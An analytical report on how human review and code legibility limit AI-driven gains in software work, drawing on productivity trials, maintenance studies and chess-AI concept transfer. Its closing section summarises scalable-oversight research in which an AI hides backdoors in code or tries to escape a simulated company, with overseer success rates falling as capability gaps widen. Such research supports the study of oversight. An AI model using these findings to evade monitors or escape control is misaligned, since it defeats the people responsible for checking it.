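When AI speeds up only part of a job, the remaining part limits how much faster the whole job can get. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with work that the processors can share. If human review takes a fraction r of a project's time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

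speed-up = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ s).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and 20 of them are review. If AI does the other work ten times faster, those 80 hours become 8, and the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did the other work instantly, the 20 hours of review would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

| Scenario | Review | Other work | Total | Speed-up |
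|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 hours | 80 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| Other work 10 times faster | 20 | 8 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Other work 100 times faster | 20 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Other work 10 times faster, review halved | 10 | 8 | 18 | 5.6 |
| Other work 10 times faster, review doubled | 40 | 8 | 48 | 2.1 |

Once AI has made the other work ten times faster, halving review time helps more than making the AI another ten times faster. The last row matters because AI-written code may take longer to review than a colleague's, either because there is more of it or because nobody on the team chose its structure. If review time doubles, more than half the gain disappears.

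Review looks like a bigger slowdown when AI speeds up the rest of the work, even if engineers read as much as before. For example, 20 hours of review adds 25% to 80 hours of other work, but 250% if AI cuts that work to 8 hours.

An engineer can offset some of the delay by reviewing one project while AI agents write the next, finishing a project every 20 hours, five times the original rate. But customers still wait 28 hours for each project, and the engineer can't exceed that rate without reading faster or reading less.

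The 20% in this example is invented, and review is rarely the only work that AI leaves to people. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on managing AI-assisted programming, estimates that writing and testing code take up roughly 25 to 35% of software development. The rest goes to review, debugging, meetings, documentation and working out what the customer needs. If AI makes only the writing and testing ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1.3 to 1.5 times faster. A company that attributed the entire shortfall to review would overstate the legibility tax.

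### More code, but not much more software

In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports the study's finding that teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes that colleagues review before they become part of the main program). Their average pull request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%.

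The companies did not measurably benefit. They released new versions no more often, changes took just as long to reach users, and the share of changes that failed did not fall. The paper attributes this to a backlog of code awaiting review. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Eastwood similarly reports that developers with AI tools write much more code than those without but do not release correspondingly more new software. AI helps mostly at the start of development, and the work then has to wait for people. Practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) also see the bottleneck moving from writing code to reviewing it, and some think companies should test job applicants on reviewing instead of writing.

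In the Faros data, review time rose a lot, but the amount of code rose more. If the 91% increase is in time per pull request, reviewers spent 1.91 times as long on pull requests 2.54 times as large, or about 25% less time per line. If it is in a team's total review time, they spent about 62% less time per line, because there were also nearly twice as many pull requests. Both figures are rough, since averages don't multiply exactly. Spending less time per line can be reasonable, for example when a reviewer skims a thousand lines of repetitive tests. Bug counts rose by 9%, less than the number of completed tasks, so there was no obvious collapse in quality, although some faults take years to appear.

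The Faros comparison also can't establish that AI caused these changes. A team with an urgent deadline might use AI heavily and merge unusually large pull requests, and it would have been short of reviewers even without AI. Researchers can address this by following the same teams before and after they get AI tools and comparing them with similar teams that get the tools later. Randomly assigning who may use AI on which task is more reliable.

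### Randomized trials

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials of the second kind. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects. They described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

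METR began the second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

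The true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates, because many of the developers and tasks that would have shown it never entered the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50% of developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

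The average also hides differences between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can predict even roughly where AI helps, they will use it mostly on those tasks, and a trial that assigns it at random will understate the benefit they get in practice.

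In these trials, the time developers spend reading and repairing an AI's code before finishing a task counts toward the task's time, so the measured effect already includes their own checking. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the first trial, estimates from screen recordings that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Without any of that work, tasks would still have taken about 1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08 times as long as they did without AI. Checking can therefore explain a good part of the slowdown in early 2025, but probably not all of it.

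The developers' records leave out the time other people spend. Suppose AI saves a developer ten minutes on a change, but a colleague then needs an extra fifteen minutes to review it. The trial would record a gain of ten minutes, though the project has lost five. Some developers also told METR that their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how much documentation they wrote. So one version might be harder for the next engineer to understand, even if both took equally long to produce. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, which is a growing problem for measuring review time.

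To measure directly how much human review slows the work, researchers would have to randomize which changes are reviewed rather than whether AI is used. They could take a set of AI-written changes, have engineers read half of them, accept the other half if they pass automated tests, and compare the two halves on total hours and on the number of faults that appeared over the following year.

### What the AI companies report

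AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so their experience may show where other firms are heading. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by the time of The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google says human developers review this code. It also reported that engineers and agents together completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. If so, the parts of the job that did not speed up took at most a sixth of the original time. Migrations mostly involve making similar changes in many places, and people were evidently not a severe bottleneck for that kind of work.

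Google's AI research as a whole has not sped up in the same way. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on its newest model, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

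The 88% measures how often people took part in the work, not how much they reviewed it, how long they spent or whether they understood the result. A person can steer an agent with two sentences of instructions and never look at the code, and a change that an agent made alone may still get a careful reading before anyone merges it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at whole research tasks instead of code changes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs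 finished models for users.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much the 46% could speed up research. Suppose a researcher's whole job consists of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents save no time on the ones they can't finish alone. The researcher would still have to do 54% of the work, so the job could go at most 1/0.54 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. In March the limit would have been 1.3. In reality agents also help with tasks they can't finish, which raises the limit, but someone may have to check the tasks they do finish, which lowers the gain. OpenAI describes humans as still central to AI development in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which also reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that price, an agent's output can cost far more than an hour of the reviewer's time, so a company could afford a lot of review if it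 were willing to wait for it.

Anthropic's figures suggest that its engineers now spend less time reviewing each line of code. They ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*. Suppose they used to spend 20% of their time on review, as in the example above. Reviewing every line as closely as before would now take 8 × 20% = 160% of their working hours. Even if they did nothing but review, they could spend only five-eighths as long on each line. The time per line must therefore have fallen, unless review used to take less than an eighth of their time. AI reviewers may be doing some of the reading, or the code may need less scrutiny, but it's also possible that nobody reads some of it closely.

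An eightfold increase in code does not imply an eightfold increase in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of AI-written code is as good as an older line and no more verbose. This is a strong assumption. Anthropic's own team rewrote the code for the Riemann proof in less than half a percent of its original length, so the number of lines can depend far more on how an AI writes than on how much it has achieved. Verbose code also takes longer to read, so it can inflate a company's measured output while increasing the time it spends on review.

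### Why review time isn't the tax

Review hours are easy to count, but they overstate the legibility tax because they include work that the company would have had to do anyway.

Suppose an engineer spends 60 minutes reviewing an AI-written change: 35 minutes working out how it works, 15 finding and fixing a fault, and 10 checking that it does what the customer asked for. If the company had accepted an unreadable version instead, someone would still have had to spend 10 minutes checking it against the customer's request, and finding the fault by testing, without understanding the code, might have taken 40. The unreadable version would then have taken 50 minutes, so the legibility tax on this change is 10 minutes, not 60. If the readable version is also easier to maintain, the net tax will be lower still.

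An overnight experiment at Google shows how much of review can consist of judging whether the work is worth keeping. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) let the model work unattended for 11 hours, searching for ways to speed up a program of about 205,000 lines. The engineers then accepted two of its optimizations and rejected four. The two they kept cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions and made the program's components load 21% faster. They spent time on the other four because the AI's suggestions are often unsuitable, and they would have had to weed those out even if they had no interest in understanding the two that worked.

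To work out the tax, a company needs to know how much review time goes to understanding the work and how much to correcting it. The figures from Faros, METR, Google and OpenAI don't separate the two. Even the 9% from METR's first trial combines reading the AI's output with cleaning it up. The two are hard to separate because an engineer often discovers a fault while working out what a piece of code does. A company could get a rough estimate by timing reviews of changes that turn out to need no correction, since most of that time must have gone to understanding. But these changes tend to be simpler, so the estimate would probably be too low for the other changes.

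More review time also doesn't mean more legibility. An engineer may need three hours to review a tangled program and 30 minutes to review a clear one that does the same thing. The extra time is spent because the tangled program is hard to understand, so it shouldn't be counted as a larger investment in legibility. If the AI had spent a little longer tidying up the program, the review would have been shorter and the engineer would have understood more.

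The opposite problem arises when reviewers approve code without reading it. An engineer who approves a 2,000-line change after four minutes would have had to read 500 lines a minute, too fast for anyone to follow the logic. The company will have a record of a quick human review, but nobody can now explain the code or safely alter it, so the four minutes were wasted. Records can also overstate the time spent on review. If the change waits three days in a queue before its four-minute approval, software that counts the time from submission to approval will register a three-day review.

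Reviewers have more reason to skim as the amount of code grows. A team that merges twice as many pull requests, each two and a half times as large, has about five times as much to read, and a reviewer who reads all of it will hold up everyone else. Faults that a careful reviewer would have caught may not appear for months, and by then it may be hard to tell who approved them.

Companies could measure how often reviewers approve changes without reading them by planting known errors in a sample of changes, recording how many the reviewers catch, and removing the errors before release. Reviewers who catch 18 of 20 planted errors are probably reading the code, and those who catch only two probably aren't. Companies could also ask a reviewer to predict what the program will do with an unusual input, which tests understanding better than a signature does. Rejections are weaker evidence, because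 a reviewer who never rejects anything may be getting good work. Still, the Google engineers turned down four out of six of the model's suggestions, so they can hardly have been approving them automatically.

Without checks of this kind, speed is a poor guide to how well a company has solved the problem. In the 100-hour project, skipping review would leave only 8 hours of work and make the project 12.5 times faster. A team that still spends 20 hours on review can be at most five times faster. A team whose code is clear enough to review in minutes could come close to the speed of skipping review, and its review times would look much like those of a team that had stopped reading the code.

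## Does legibility pay for itself in maintenance and debugging?

A team that stops reading its code saves hours immediately, but may lose them later when it has to change that code. Companies keep changing software for years after release because customers want new features, laws change and faults turn up. People can safely change only code they understand, so keeping it readable may save more time in maintenance than it takes.

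### How much time goes into understanding code

Before AI assistants became common, programmers spent much of their working time understanding existing code. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) cites one study that put the share at about 70% and a field study of 78 professionals at two Chinese companies that put it at about 58%. Senior developers in the Chinese study spent a smaller share than junior ones, according to *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021). *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) timed 34 changes and found a median share of 50%, with wide variation between changes. It also describes hard data on the question as scarce.

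Legibility can save only part of the time spent understanding code, because even clear code takes a while to read. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) cites a finding that one common kind of tangled code takes 39.5% longer to understand. If understanding takes 58% of the time in clear code, the same job in tangled code takes 0.42 + 0.58 × 1.395 ≈ 1.23 times as long. This difference is substantial, but much smaller than the 58% might suggest.

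### Defects and delays in bad code

Tornhill and Borg also tried to measure the wider effects of bad code. They collected 6 to 12 months of records from 39 commercial codebases, with 30,737 files in 14 programming languages. Software from CodeScene, the company where Tornhill works, scored each file from 1 to 10 based on features that make code hard to follow, such as duplicated sections and functions that do too much. The researchers then matched the scores with the companies' own records of defects and finished tasks.

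| | Healthy (8 to 10) | Warning (4 to 8) | Alert (below 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
| Defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average time per task | 5.4 days | 9.7 days | 12.2 days |
| Average longest task | 10.5 days | 23.6 days | 90.2 days |

The worst files had 15 times as many defects as the healthy ones, and tasks in them took 124% longer on average. Those tasks were also much harder to schedule, since the longest took about nine times as long as the longest tasks in healthy files.

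These figures don't show how much a company would save by rewriting its bad files. A payroll file that covers the tax rules of thirty countries will be complicated, and slow and risky to change, however carefully somebody writes it. Tornhill and Borg compared files that do different jobs, so they can't separate the difficulty of the job from the quality of the code. They acknowledge that defects could also lead to bad code, because repeated repairs can make a file messy. They counted defects per file, not per line, so a long file that people edit every week will collect more defects than a short one that nobody touches.

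Even taken at face value, the results suggest that cleaning up the worst code has limited benefits. The 350 files in the bottom group were about 1% of the total and had roughly 12% of the defects. Most defects were in healthy files because there were so many of those files.

### Is AI-assisted code harder for the next person?

The data for *Code Red* come from before AI assistants were common. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code that people write with AI is harder for others to extend. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a Java recipe-finding application, about half of them with AI. In the second, 75 new people, most of them professional developers, each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

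In the second phase, developers took a median of 136 minutes with the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with the rest. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either. People who used AI in the first phase finished in about 31% less time, so they may have saved time without slowing down the next developer.

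But an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate negative effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase finished it, and the completion times exclude anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing. The tools date from late 2024, when people mostly used AI to complete lines or answer questions, and nobody in the study handed the whole task to an agent.

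Borg and colleagues also cite a study of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The projects produced code much faster afterwards, but the code became more complex and set off substantially more warnings from automated checks.

### What programmers miss when they don't write the code

Everyone in the second phase of *Echoes of AI* was new to the code, so the experiment could not measure the advantage of having written it yourself. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured that advantage with 35 students, academics and developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with a language model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each program and asked the participants to find them.

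| | Own code | AI-assisted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Using AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added 30 seconds of searching, so a programmer could debug the program about 20 times before using up the time AI had saved. But the participants also missed one in five errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with about one in nine in their own, and an error that reaches customers can easily take more than ten minutes to deal with. The difference in time per error between AI-assisted code and their own was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

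The programs were tiny, and the participants wrote and debugged them in the same session. Having written the code may help more in a large system, but it helps less as the author forgets the details, and it stops helping when the author leaves. After that, how readable the code is matters more than who wrote it, because everyone is in the position of the people reading unseen code, who needed more than twice as long per error.

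Relying on AI can also leave people with less of the general knowledge they need for repairs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had the assistant scored about 50%, against about 65% for the others (p = 0.01). Anthropic, whose fellows program supported the work, gives the gap as 17 points, but the difference was 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 points. The gap was largest on questions about debugging.

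The AI group was not significantly faster, at about 23 minutes compared with 25 (p = 0.39). The four people who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others let the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%, which suggests that understanding AI-written code may take only a few extra minutes on a small task. But six people are far too few to establish this, and they chose their own methods, so the two who asked questions may have been keener to learn.

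In the opinion piece *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers have concluded. The trial shows that people using AI learned less about one library in a single session, but it doesn't show that AI made them slower. Learning less matters for maintenance if they later have no help when fixing code that uses that library.

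### Comprehension debt

When a team keeps accepting code it doesn't understand, it builds up comprehension debt, the extra work it will later take to run a system that nobody responsible for it understands. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) credits the term to the programmer Jason Gorman and distinguishes it from technical debt, which comes from shortcuts in the code itself. Engineers can find technical debt by inspecting the code, but comprehension debt depends on what people know, so even a well-organized program can have a lot of it if nobody has ever read it.

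Teams may therefore not notice that they don't understand their code until somebody has to change it or deal with an emergency, as practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) point out. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described deliberately keeping code that worked and putting off understanding it so that they could move on. That can be sensible, since a company that throws a program away after a month may never need to understand it. The problem is not new. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) notes that programmers have long copied solutions from websites without understanding them.

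It is hard to find a documented emergency in which engineers could not repair AI-written code quickly because nobody understood it. Amazon looked like a possible example in March 2026, after a series of outages. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a draft document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was gone by the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

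In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, the bank Chase and several other organizations within five days. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, links some of them to patches for security flaws that AI had found, which is a different problem from unreadable AI code. Woodruff (2026), in the opinion piece *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, argues that people had written and reviewed the failed systems in the traditional way. According to Woodruff, a faulty fix at Microsoft had been in use for more than three months before it caused trouble. Woodruff worries about what will happen as companies read less of their code, but the outages mainly show that careful human review doesn't prevent every failure.

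Surveys suggest that trouble with AI code is common. Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) describes a report in which four in five organizations had experienced outages because of AI code. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey that identifies debugging and understanding code as the new bottleneck, though Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of failures, paid for that survey. These surveys are weak evidence that comprehension debt slows repairs, because an outage caused by AI code may still be easy to fix. Clear cases may exist, since companies rarely publish detailed accounts of their failures.

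### What if AI does the repairs?

The case for savings so far assumes that people maintain the code. If AI agents maintain it instead, keeping it readable to people may save nothing. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* already asks the AI to find and fix faults in code that people can't understand, then reruns the tests.

A company might be able to replace its old code instead of repairing it. Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, considers a future in which agents routinely write a new program from the requirements, the tests and the records of how the old one ran. This could be cheaper than fixing years of shortcuts, and the new program might avoid most of them. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that large companies adopt a version of this, with people maintaining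 the specification and agents regenerating the code.

Treude also identifies a serious weakness in the idea. Old code may contain knowledge that nobody recorded elsewhere. For example, a company's overnight order program might pause for two seconds between batches because the warehouse's computer once crashed without the pause. If nobody wrote that down, a new program without the pause could pass every test, run faster than the old one, and crash the warehouse's computer on its first night. An engineer who had read the old code might have asked what the pause was for. An agent might ask too if the company gave it the old code, but asking would help only if somebody still knew the answer.

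Readable code could still save money if it also helped the agents. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to tidy up 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests without changing what the programs did. The researchers used CodeScene's score to divide the programs into clearer and less clear ones, then tested how often the models broke each kind. All five medium-sized models broke the clearer programs less often. The most reliable of the five, Qwen3-Coder, broke 19% of the clearer programs and 28% of the others.

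The advantage was much smaller for the strongest systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of the clearer programs and 16% of the others, and the coding agent Claude Code, which used the same model, broke 4% and 5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers tested these systems on only 1,000 programs and could have missed a small benefit. Claude Code often made only safe changes, such as renaming variables, which helps explain why it broke so few programs.

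The clearer programs may also have solved easier problems. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) controlled for this by comparing pairs of projects that behaved identically. In each pair, agents had either cleaned up a messy project or made a clean one messier. Over 660 trials, Claude Code completed its tasks equally often in both versions. In the clean versions, it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies usually pay for) and returned to files it had already visited 34% less often.

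A company that spends $1,000 on agents to maintain a program would therefore save only $70 or $80 by keeping it clean, less than it would pay an engineer to spend an afternoon tidying it. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells software for checking code quality and would benefit from evidence that clean code helps agents succeed, yet the study found no effect on success. The two versions of each project had the same overall structure, so the result applies only to ordinary mess. Agents might do worse with a design that no person could follow.

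Problems might also build up if agents extend their own code for a long time. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents' success rate fell from 80% to 38% over 98 successive stages of development. The later stages may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that messy code was the cause. However, agents did not seem to tidy code much on their own initiative. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) found that only 0.3% of the changes agents submitted had descriptions that mentioned making code easier to read.

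For now, this evidence suggests that legibility produces savings mainly because people need to understand the code. Cleaner code seems to make capable agents slightly more efficient but not much more reliable, and the gain in reliability may shrink further as agents improve.

### When the savings exceed the cost

The savings from legibility depend on how long the program lasts, how often it changes, how much its failures cost and how much of the repair work falls to people. A rough estimate is

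savings = years in use × (changes by people per year × saving per change + failures people must fix per year × saving per failure).

Suppose the overnight order program will run for ten years and need 12 changes a year, and readable code saves $200 of an engineer's time on each change. Suppose also that the program fails badly once every two years, each hour of failure costs $5,000, and an engineer who understands the program can fix it three hours sooner. Legibility then saves $2,400 a year on changes and an average of $7,500 a year on failures, or $99,000 in total over ten years.

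If AI makes 90% of the changes and fixes half of the failures, the savings fall to $39,900, nearly all from the failures that people still have to fix. The table compares this program with a similar one whose failures cost only $100 an hour, and with a script that a company uses for a month and changes once.

| Program | Savings if people do all repairs | Savings if AI does most repairs |
|---|---|---|
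| Ten years, failures cost $5,000 an hour | $99,000 | $39,900 |
| Ten years, failures cost $100 an hour | $25,500 | $3,150 |
| One month, one change, no serious failures | $200 | $20 |

If readability costs $10,000 in lost speed, review and delay, it pays for itself in the program with expensive failures, no matter who does the repairs. In the program with cheap failures, it pays for itself only if people do most of the work. In the script, it wouldn't pay for itself even if it cost far less. Regenerating the code every year would reduce the savings, because each version would last only a year. People might then get a similar benefit from a readable specification.

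The estimate for AI repairs assumes that understanding the code saves as much time per failure as before. It could save more, because the failures that reach people will tend to be the ones agents couldn't fix. Those are likely to be difficult, and the engineers who handle them may have had little recent practice. A company that hands routine maintenance to AI therefore still has good reason to keep the code readable wherever a long failure would be very expensive.

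## Does the tax grow as AI surpasses human experts?

An engineer who takes over a repair that an agent couldn't finish has to understand a problem that was too hard for the agent. As AI improves, people will more and more often face a capability gap, meaning that the AI that produces the work is more skilled than the person or system that must check it. A wider gap could affect three quantities:

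- *Accuracy lost*: the gross loss from insisting on a legible design, whether in accuracy, speed or some other kind of performance.
- *Time per item*: how long a person needs to follow one design, proof or program.
- *Coverage*: the share of all the work that people manage to follow.

The time needed to understand each design can fall while the share of designs that people understand also falls. Suppose AI gets better at explaining its designs, so that an engineer needs 20 minutes for each one instead of an hour, but it also produces ten times as many. An engineer who used to have just enough time to follow every design can now follow only 30% of them.

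### Why the tax might grow

People will not read much faster as AI improves, and they can keep only a few unfamiliar ideas in mind at once. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI has made their own mathematical work about 50% more productive. But they argue that doing mathematics includes understanding it, which limits how fast a person can go no matter how good AI becomes. They think that limit is still a long way off.

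The best designs may also depend on concepts that people haven't developed yet. Adhikari's team needed months to understand a gravitational-wave detector that relied on one unfamiliar idea. A design that combined twenty such ideas, each building on the one before, could take far more than twenty times as long to understand.

If an AI is far enough ahead of the person checking its work, giving that person extra time may not help at all. A ten-year-old could spend a year on a proof in number theory and still be unable to judge whether it was right. Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar when their training broke down with a verifier that was too small.

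The gap can also widen because people become worse at reviewing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as AI does more of the thinking, reviewers lose their first-hand grasp of the work and become less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

### Why it might not

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to how people can recognize a name that they couldn't recall. But it also cites work in which language models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

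Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that checking becomes easier when somebody points to a possible error. They asked a fairly weak AI model to judge solutions to research-level maths problems. It scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the same model had to decide only whether a particular claimed error was real and serious, it scored 0.90.

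Better AI can also help explain and criticize work, as the much shorter rewrite of the Riemann proof suggests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models produce work that is harder to criticize but are also better critics.

The accuracy lost to legibility can rise or fall as AI improves. Suppose a weak AI finds only designs that engineers can follow, and the best scores 80. Requiring a legible design then sacrifices no accuracy. A stronger AI finds an illegible design that scores 95 and a legible one that scores 88, a loss of 7. For an even stronger AI, those scores might be 100 and 97, which would reduce the loss to 3. But if its best legible design scored only 89, the loss would rise to 11. Whether the loss grows depends partly on whether people can learn the concepts that the better designs use.

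### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a test because computers have been better than the best human players for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found that its network represented many human chess concepts. A system can therefore surpass people and still share many of their concepts.

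Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not share, and tried to teach them:

1. Compare the moves AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and find a pattern in its internal numbers that separates them. Each pattern is a candidate concept.
2. Keep a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero doesn't already know it and can learn it from examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
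3. Of those left, keep the ones that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. This removed another 27.1%.
4. Give grandmasters puzzles that involve the remaining concepts, show them AlphaZero's solutions, and then test them on new puzzles.

Four grandmasters took part, including current and former world champions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
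|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one concept that a grandmaster did not learn, AlphaZero accepts fewer pieces in return for more space on the board. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

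The results are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call them only a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching, so the second set may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. The experiment also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the 97.6% that the researchers discarded mixed any concepts that were too hard to teach with familiar ideas and with patterns that applied to only one position.

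Other players would probably have learned less. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the move sequences chess programs recommend are often too complicated for most players to use. If the same is true in engineering, a few top specialists might still follow the best designs while most engineers could not. The share of designs that anyone understood would then depend on how many those specialists had time to read.

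A whole community can learn gradually, though. Dharna and colleagues cite research showing that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, beat one of the world's best players with moves that astonished experts. But players can improve without catching up to the AI. Even after the lessons, the chess grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time.

### How oversight changes with the gap

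Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how a capability gap affects a weaker AI's chance of overseeing a stronger one. They set up four games between an overseer and an AI that tries to defeat it, and rated both sides with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)).

The gap is how many points the other AI is ahead of the overseer in that game. With no gap, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time with a gap of 200 points and 9% with a gap of 400.

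Each model also has a general rating, based on how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. Engels and colleagues expect general ability to affect skill at a game in three stages. A model too weak to understand the game gains nothing from being slightly more capable. Once it understands the game, its rating in the game rises steadily with its general rating. When it plays as well as possible, extra ability stops helping, as in tic-tac-toe.

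The researchers then estimated how often trusted models could bridge a large general gap in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 66% of the time. The table gives the estimated success rates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success rate |
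|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that an AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure does not show real success, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates would fall further if the gap were larger.

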